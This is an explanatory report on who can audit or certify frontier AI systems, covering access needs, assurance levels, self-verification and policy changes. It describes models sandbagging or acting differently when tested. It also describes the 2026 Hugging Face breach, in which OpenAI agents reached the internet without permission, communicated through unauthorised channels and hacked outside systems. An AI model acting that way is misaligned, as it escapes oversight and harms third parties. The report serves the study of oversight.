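# Who Should Audit or Certify Frontier AI Systems, and Who Has the Capacity

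## What does it mean to audit or certify a frontier AI system?

In an audit of a frontier AI system, an auditor checks the developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and judges whether they meet it. An authorised body may then certify the system or the company by formally declaring that it meets the standard. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI at or near the current limit of capability. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and sell these systems.

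Frontier AI developers claim that their models will refuse to help with cyberattacks, do not lie to users, and are secure against theft. Many of these claims appear in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Developers keep much of the supporting evidence private, partly for good reason, since a full description of a safeguard would help people break it. Outsiders can either take the developer's word or rely on someone competent who has examined the evidence. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who that should be, and inconsistent vocabulary makes the disagreement harder to follow. For instance, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" for everything from exploratory testing to monitoring, while the standards profession distinguishes testing from auditing.

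### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation, licence

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations test for capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and others for bad conduct, such as lying. An evaluation produces a measurement, which is often fragile. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results hold outside the test setting.

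An audit also needs a requirement to measure against. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to set those requirements beforehand so that the auditor knows what information to look for. If a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, for example, that is an evaluation result. It becomes audit evidence once there is a requirement to compare it with, such as a company policy that no model scoring above 50% goes on sale without extra safeguards. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same point about testing in general. It explains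 that a test can be the basis for a statement that a product conforms, but does not contain that statement.

The statement is an "attestation", and its name depends on who issues it. ISO/IEC call it a declaration when a company vouches for its own product, and certification when an independent third party does so. Accreditation is a third party's statement that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. An outside consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work in ISO/IEC's terms.

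The ISO/IEC vocabulary is awkward to apply strictly to governments. It counts regulators that protect consumers among the second parties, those with a user's interest in the product, and has no term for attestation by a second party. Ordinary usage is looser, and people speak of aviation authorities certifying aircraft. The debate about AI also uses the word this way, so a certifier may be public or private as long as it has the authority.

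A licence is legal permission from the state, without which a company may not sell or operate a product. Certification can exist without licensing. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester, built its business on manufacturers who chose to pay for its mark because buyers avoided goods without one. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that drugs have needed approval before sale only since the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. A state can also make a certificate a condition of a licence, and a certifier's mistake then matters much more because it affects which products reach the market.

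### A definition made for frontier AI

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues set out to adapt this older practice to AI. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

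The definition has two halves because a company can easily pass verification alone by claiming very little. One that claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release will pass any check of that claim. The second half lets the auditor hold the company to the law, its own policies or good industry practice, whatever it chose to claim. The access condition excludes most of what outsiders do today. Someone who tests a public chatbot cannot see the versions a company uses only internally, or learn whether the company left out an unwelcome result.

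Brundage and colleagues define "frontier" systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so the companies covered change as the technology advances. They focus on models whose developers keep the weights private, because models that anyone can download raise different problems.

The paper concludes that, as of December 2025, auditing in the full sense it defines did not yet exist. Yet it counts a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage among the first audits at the lowest of its AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These statements seem slightly inconsistent, but the most likely reading is that parts of the practice exist and nobody has yet combined them. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research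 and Transluce, organisations that test models and would presumably do much of the auditing. The wording of the definition does not favour them, though, since a government institute can also be a third party.

### Three things to audit

*AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) says that the object of an AI audit, the thing being examined, is still unclear and could be the training data, the development process, the finished model or the company's management. Stein and colleagues reduce the possibilities to three: the model, the developer's security and its governance.

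In a model audit, auditors assess what the system can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. Their methods include benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks, adversarial tests, in which experts try to provoke dangerous output, and studies of the model's effects on users and society. Some methods need only black-box access, to the model's inputs and outputs, while others need white-box access, to its internal workings.

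Security audits check whether outsiders or disloyal insiders could get at the company's software and data. They cover locks and guards as well as networks. Governance audits mostly use documents and interviews to find out how the company identifies risks, who may stop a release, and what happens in an emergency.

A good audit result for one part of an AI company, such as its models or its security, is little evidence about the other parts. A model may refuse every dangerous request in testing and still be dangerous if a thief can copy it and train the refusals away. A company with excellent security may have managers who overrule the safety team whenever a launch is near. Brundage and colleagues call treating one part as the whole an "abstraction error", and they want auditors to assess the entire company. But in their survey of outside assessments up to the end of 2025, most of the work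 concerned models, and comparatively little covered governance or safety culture.

### Three steps and four kinds of actor

Stein and colleagues divide an audit, whatever its object, into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a benchmark, developing the method means choosing or writing tasks that suit the audit's purpose, which may take a chemist or a security specialist as well as a programmer. Collecting the evidence means running the model on those tasks, often after considerable engineering work. Judging it means deciding what the scores imply, whether more tests are necessary and what the developer has to fix.

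Four kinds of actor could do this work:

- **Developers** know their systems best and already hold the evidence. They also want to sell the product.
- **Independent evaluators** stand outside both the developer and the government. Some are non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research; others are businesses. An evaluator whose staff work inside a developer, with access to internal systems, is an embedded evaluator.
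- **Public bodies** include regulators and government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release.
- **International bodies** so far mostly write standards, as ISO and IEC do, or bring national institutes together to compare their methods. Brundage and colleagues see the checking of compliance with a future AI treaty as a further use for auditing.

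Different parties can carry out different steps of an audit because each step has different requirements. Writing a good method takes expertise, which the company under audit can supply without harm. Collecting evidence takes access and many hours of labour. Judging the results requires independence above all, because a biased person can turn a bad result into a pass at this step.

Older industries divide the work this way. Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing regimes, mostly American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. For cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, everyone contributes to the method, public bodies and the operators' own staff gather the evidence, and only public bodies decide. The study records who does what but doesn't measure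 how well each arrangement works, so it can't be used to rank them.

AI has at least one example of its own. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, agreed to develop tests jointly with Scale AI, a private company. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company would run the tests for any developer who volunteered, and the developer would choose whether to share the results with the government. The government would therefore help design the method, while a private company collected the evidence. The announcement compared the tests to college readiness exams but mentioned no pass mark, so the arrangement provided for evaluations but left open the final step of an audit, judging the results.

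### One requirement, from rule to certificate

One requirement an auditor might check is that model weights are protected against theft by a named class of attacker. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the developer cannot monitor how that copy is used or switch it off.

A security rule must name the class of attacker it covers, because a lone criminal and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences, and nobody can audit a rule that asks merely for good security. The rule's author must also choose between a performance standard and a design standard. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the difference with a water pipe: a performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. A rule that names an attacker is a performance standard. It leaves the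 developer free to choose the defences, but it makes the auditor's work harder because there is no checklist. The rule must also cover every part of the system that matters to its security. The same primer warns against judging the safety of a coffee pot by a standard that covers only its cord, and a rule about the servers that store the model weights would be too narrow if it ignored the employees who can log in to them.

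A developer could write this rule into its own safety policy, a regulator could impose it, or an international standards body could agree on it for everyone. Governments would have a clear advantage in drafting it, because their security services know more than most companies about what hostile states can do.

Some of an auditor's evidence comes from documents, such as records of who has had access to the weights, descriptions of procedures, and reports from earlier reviews. An auditor can also interview staff or ask for a walkthrough, in which someone traces a task from start to finish while the auditor watches. Penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in, provides further evidence. Brundage and colleagues value it because these testers look for failures that no checklist anticipates and combine small weaknesses into a large one.

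The developer's engineers would have to produce the records. A private security firm could do the interviews and attempt the break-in. If the named attacker is a foreign state, a public body with security clearances is the more natural choice for at least part of the work, because the techniques it needs to imitate may be secret and a full list of the weaknesses it finds would help a thief.

Suppose the hired attackers try for three weeks and fail. That is good evidence if the rule requires protection against ordinary criminals, but weak evidence if it requires protection against an intelligence service with years of patience and the means to bribe an employee. ISO/IEC distinguish whether the evidence was suitable and adequate from whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirement. Faveri and colleagues ask whether "good enough" to pass means 50%, 80% or 81%, and for theft there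 may be no such percentage. So someone has to judge whether the evidence is enough. An independent auditor or a regulator could do it. The developer's security chief could too, but outsiders would then be back to taking the company's word.

A developer's own announcement that its weights are safe is a declaration, but the same statement is a certificate if it comes from an independent firm or a public body with the authority to issue it. If the certifier is a private firm, an accreditation body can vouch for it. If the law forbids the developer to operate the model without the certificate, the certificate becomes part of a licence. An international body might set the terms on which one country accepts another's certificates.

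A useful certificate would specify the attacker, models and sites it covers, and it would need a way to lapse. Standards bodies already provide for repeat checks, which they call surveillance, and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, but AI companies change their systems faster than most manufacturers do. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to become invalid automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. Moving the weights to a new data centre might be enough to invalidate this kind of certificate.

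### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and other developers disclosed incidents of their own. In September, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from the inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pledge allows either an auditor or an evaluator, but an auditor has to say whether the company meets a standard, while an evaluator can just report a measurement. NPR found that outside evaluators still work without a uniform set of rules.

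## What does an auditor need in order to check a safety claim?

An auditor of a frontier AI system needs independence, staff, money, expertise, computing power, access, a secure way to handle secrets, and some means of making the company answer. A developer that checks itself has nearly all of these except independence, while outsiders usually start with independence and have to get much of the rest from the company they are checking.

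### Independence, people and computing power

An auditor must be independent of the company it audits for its favorable findings to be credible. If an auditor that depends on a company finds nothing wrong with the company's model, readers cannot tell whether the model is safe or the auditor was lenient. They can still trust a report of a serious fault, because the auditor had something to lose by reporting it. Payment is the obvious source of dependence, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free of political influence, and want waiting periods for people who move between the companies and the auditors. The auditor should also choose its own measures, since a company could pick tests its model will pass.

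An auditor short of staff or money can report the faults it finds, but it can't conclude much about what it had no time to examine. More money can't always make up for a short deadline. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It got four, NPR reports, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A bigger budget would have let SecureBio assign more biologists, but some experiments take longer than four days however many people work on them.

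An auditor needs expertise to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the test was poor. Models often fail because the tester phrased the task badly or gave them the wrong tools. Getting a model to perform at its best, which evaluators call elicitation, is a skill that a biologist may lack, while an engineer who has it may not notice that the model's laboratory advice is wrong. Brundage and colleagues expect few organisations to cover every field, so they suggest that a lead auditor hire subcontractors for specialised work such as biosafety and take responsibility for the whole audit.

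Computing power limits what an auditor can conclude about rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. An auditor who runs 100 attempts will see nothing about 90% of the time, and would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. That many short questions cost little, but an AI agent may work for hours on a single attempt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, researchers at the 90th percentile of agent use consumed $23,000 worth of it a day at list prices. An auditor who did the same for 20 business days would spend $460,000, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole basic audit to cost. Developers can provide the computing power free, as they partly do for METR, but NPR reports that METR acknowledges this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

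### Access to the model

An auditor with black-box access can see only a model's inputs and outputs, which is roughly the access a customer has. This is enough to find dangerous answers, and one dangerous answer proves that a fault exists. Refusals are harder to interpret because the model may not know the answer, its training may have taught it to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. The difference matters because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter.

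For this reason, even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe gives the auditor more access than a customer has. The auditor can switch the filters on and off, compare several versions of the model and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. To find the worst case, they also suggest testing "helpful-only" versions, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests.

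With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to see whether an ability that seemed to be missing appears. Grey-box access falls in between. For example, an auditor might be able to fine-tune a model on the company's servers but not copy the weights, or see the activations for only some inputs. The boundaries are loose. Brundage and colleagues' most basic audit includes access to the model's scores for each possible next word, which could equally count as grey-box access.

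An auditor with only black-box access can report that its own prompts failed to bring out a capability, but it can't establish that the capability is absent.

### Access to what lies outside the model

An auditor with complete access to one model still can't check a developer's other models. Developers keep research models, previews for business partners and versions with different safeguards for particular customers, and the best-known model may not be the riskiest. Developers can also change how a system behaves without changing the weights, by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. Auditors therefore need deployment records to confirm that the public is using the system they tested.

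Auditors need other records to answer questions that they cannot settle by prompting the model. If a developer claims that it kept dangerous material out of the training data, an auditor needs the training records to check. Logs of internal tests show whether the company reported all its results or only the favorable ones. With compute accounting, a record of how the company used its computing power, an auditor can look for large training runs that the company did not disclose. Minutes and decision logs show who approved a release and on what grounds.

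Auditors also interview staff, because people often depart from written policy in ways the documents won't show. But staff can be wrong about their own company. When METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's rate of progress in 2026, employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR could discount the polls because it also had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, while an auditor with only interviews would have had little to check them against.

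### Secrets, and the power to compel answers

An auditor who cannot protect a company's secrets is unlikely to see them, and must rely on what the company chooses to disclose. Weights and security documents are worth stealing, and privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some of the material. Companies planning a merger already handle a similar problem by letting a "clean team", whose members take no part in the relevant commercial decisions, study confidential files in an isolated environment. Brundage and colleagues propose much the same for AI, with auditors working on company premises or on monitored devices, and different auditors seeing different parts of the material.

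An auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that can see them can train its next model to pass. A secure testing environment therefore has to protect both the questions and the model. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried out this kind of mutual protection with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using secure areas on Nvidia chips, but so far only on small systems outside production.

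Even when the auditor sees all the evidence it needs, readers of its report may not. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR for much of its conclusion, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

An auditor without legal power sees only what the company agrees to show and cannot establish that nothing important is missing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR found no such requirement in autumn 2026. It reported that the EU's AI Act recommends but doesn't require that large developers use outside evaluators.

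Brundage and colleagues borrow an idea from financial auditing and argue that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. This could work where customers, insurers or regulators act on audit reports, but a company that loses nothing from a bad report can keep refusing.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors will rarely have everything they need, so the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose set out what the auditor sees, how much time it has and what it still assumes. The table shows their assessment as of January 2026.

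| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Readiness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, through black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Nearly everything the company states | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Achievable, with early pilots done | $300,000–$600,000 |
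| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access for months; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews; past incidents | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release rules in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models for years; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
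| AAL-4, very high | All the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly unknown way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | The company complies even if it is trying hard to cheat | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels look mainly for mistakes, sloppiness and gaps between policy and practice, so they could miss a hidden training run or a well-organised fraud. From AAL-3 upwards, auditors treat deception as a real possibility, so the rules for auditors are stricter. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company has to pay them.

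AAL-4 draws on arms control. Several teams with nothing in common would check the same facts independently, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and technicians would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think that the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety, and that governments would probably have to take part.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It judges that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and its dates for both assume that significant investment will begin soon. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. At the start of 2026, nobody could produce an audit that ruled out deliberate deception by a developer, so anyone relying on an audit was also relying on the company's honesty.

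Real arrangements don't always match a level, because each level combines access, time and independence. SecureBio's four days, for example, fall well short of the few weeks that AAL-1 normally takes, regardless of the access it had.

### Checking one claim: no substantial help with dangerous biology

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no substantial help with dangerous biology. Someone first has to define "novice" and "substantial help" and decide what to compare the model with. The sensible comparison is an ordinary internet search, because much of the information is already online. The auditor also needs to know whether the claim covers the product with its safeguards or the underlying model. An ordinary account might be enough to start testing the product, but testing the underlying model requires the helpful-only version.

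A question set is the cheapest check. Specialists write the questions once, and an evaluator can then run them on every new version of the model for little more than the cost of computing. A low score is fairly reassuring if the elicitation was competent, since a model can't give much help with a subject it doesn't know. A high score shows much less about whether a novice could succeed with the model's help, because laboratory work also takes practical skill, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

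In expert red-teaming, biologists question the model and try to get past its safeguards. This costs more because it takes days or weeks of scarce specialists' time and has to be repeated for important new versions. It's the better way to find particular failures, because experts can follow up a vague answer and recognise a dangerous one. But it's a poor way to measure how much the model helps novices, because the experts already have the knowledge novices lack. If the experts find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and how much time they had.

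The most direct test of the claim is a human trial, in which researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a preregistered trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for dangerous work. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

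The result appears to support the developer's claim, but the percentages reflect only four people who finished in one group and five in the other. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed it more often than not. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from that base rate would have required about 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have somewhat reduced a novice's chance of success, or may have more than doubled it. Whether the claim passes depends on how the auditor defines "substantial", which it should do before seeing the results.

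Trials are also slow. This one ran in the summer of 2025 and tested the models of that time, so it's weak evidence about models on sale at the end of 2026. It also needed a laboratory, supervisors and participants willing to spend weeks on it, none of which an evaluator could organise in the four days SecureBio had.

An auditor can use the question set as a screen. While a model still fails it badly, the auditor may need little other evidence. Once models do well on it, as they did before this trial, the questions can no longer support the safety claim, and the auditor has to get stronger evidence or say that it doesn't know whether the claim is true.

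### Problems that better access does not solve

Some weaknesses in audits come from the science of evaluation itself, so they affect a government laboratory with full access as much as a small non-profit with an ordinary account. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex.

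Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, or it may deliberately do worse on a capability test, which evaluators call sandbagging. A sandbagged score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. An auditor with white-box access can search the model's activations for signs of either behaviour, but may not find them.

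Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic, telling NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs don't game their tasks for any very long-term goal. If he is right, that rules out the most alarming explanation for odd test results, but the results could still be inaccurate. His evidence also presumably comes in part from the kind of testing that Selsam doubts.

Good results may also fail to carry over to real use. The best-known example is METR's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that this measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. Much of the argument comes from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves other autonomous agents, and few penalize mistakes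 or require careful use of a limited resource.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the difference matters. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight. In February, METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is rough, since the models and tasks differ and OpenAI measured its own agents. But success rates within OpenAI also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code, and no single test score would have predicted that range.

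An auditor can tolerate tests that exaggerate what a model can do, because relying on them leads to too much caution about dangerous capabilities. Tests of conduct can lead to too little caution, because a model that behaves well in a tidy test may behave badly in a messy workplace.

Tests also become too easy as new models improve. METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, because it fits a curve to the success rates and reads off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the model solves nearly everything, there are too few failures to fix the upper end of the curve. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared the next month and solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,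 points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had a range of 5 to 66 hours. An auditor could still use that result to show that the model can do long tasks, but not to support a claim that some longer task is beyond it.

METR's further update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, and it is harder for a model to reach the top score on them, but they make the auditor's work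 more expensive. METR rates a task by how long people take to do it, so a month-long task can take a month of a specialist's time before any model attempts it. An open-ended answer also needs another specialist to mark it.

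## How far can developers verify their own systems?

Developers can examine their own systems more thoroughly than anyone else and act on a finding within minutes, but they are not independent. The incidents of 2026 also showed that a developer with full access can overlook or misread its own evidence.

### The case for self-verification

Full access lets a developer look for faults on a large scale. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company searched its records for similar cases. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and found an intrusion into an Australian government portal. An outside evaluator would have needed OpenAI's permission and a great deal of computing power to do the same.

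Developers' knowledge of their own systems helps them explain faults as well as find them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the misconduct of the company's agents partly to the hacking test they were taking. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that one training run had rewarded agents for similar misconduct. An outsider might have seen the agents misbehave but could hardly have learned why without the records of earlier runs.

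A developer can also switch a system off. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations the day it started investigating, and it later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outside auditor can usually only ask for a pause. Aviation authorities can order a halt, but they still delegate some certification work to manufacturers' own engineers.

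### What developers use to check themselves

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of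 the damage at Hugging Face.

Besides system cards for new models, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover its public models together and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must estimate the overall risk in each report and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

In a conventional internal audit, employees who did not do the work check it and report to the board, so that the managers concerned cannot suppress the findings. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists draft each Risk Report and separate internal reviewers look for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors,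 normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve a report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and release models, oversees compliance with the policy and receives complaints that someone has broken it. The officer therefore supervises decisions they helped to make. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting staff complain to another executive, and by also sending complaints about the officer to a board member. It also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

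In September 2026, OpenAI proposed another tool, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Suppose a developer wants to test how well a model can hack, and claims that the test will not harm anyone outside the company. It might argue that the test environment is sealed off from the internet, that monitors watch the agents, and that staff will stop the run if a monitor raises an alarm. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can reject one part without judging the whole system from scratch. But the developer still chooses which parts to include, and may leave out an assumption it has never thought to question.

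### A standard the developer can rewrite

A developer that verifies itself sets the standard, gathers the evidence and judges the result. It can also change the standard if the result would be inconvenient. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example of such a change.

Anthropic's old policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It also turned a requirement for a later stage, protecting model weights against theft by hostile states, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It still promises to delay a highly capable model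 in some circumstances, for example if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick tests, which leaves the risk uncertain. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company may be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

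Williams and Freund report another justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic was in effect conceding that its own rules could bias its judgement.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. The old text also had an escape clause in case competitors did not take equivalent precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, even though it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

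These reasons are plausible, but they are little help to someone who was relying on the original commitment. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned the rule was unwise or because it found the rule expensive. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust, so no outsider has to agree.

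In a smaller case, Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025 so that its level 3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It first activated its level 3 safeguards that same month. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to get around the safeguards on the public version. That may well be right, but an auditor checking the company against its own standard would have been applying a less demanding one. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy after version 3.0.

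A developer can also use this freedom to tighten its rules. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework and restricted what its research systems could reach, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Outside review could make up for some of this. Version 3.0 requires it only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions, and Anthropic decides whether each condition holds. The company has invited scrutiny anyway, including METR's examination of its rate of progress. But Williams and Freund write that until broader review exists, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are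 safe, and which arguments are good enough. OpenAI's head of global affairs also calls for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models inside its own research systems. The table lists the main dates from OpenAI's account, plus the June alert reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

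| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an unauthorised channel to communicate, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff, who decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and later resumed the evaluations | OpenAI's security team, which did not grasp the wider problem |
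| 10–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the breach | OpenAI's security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | |

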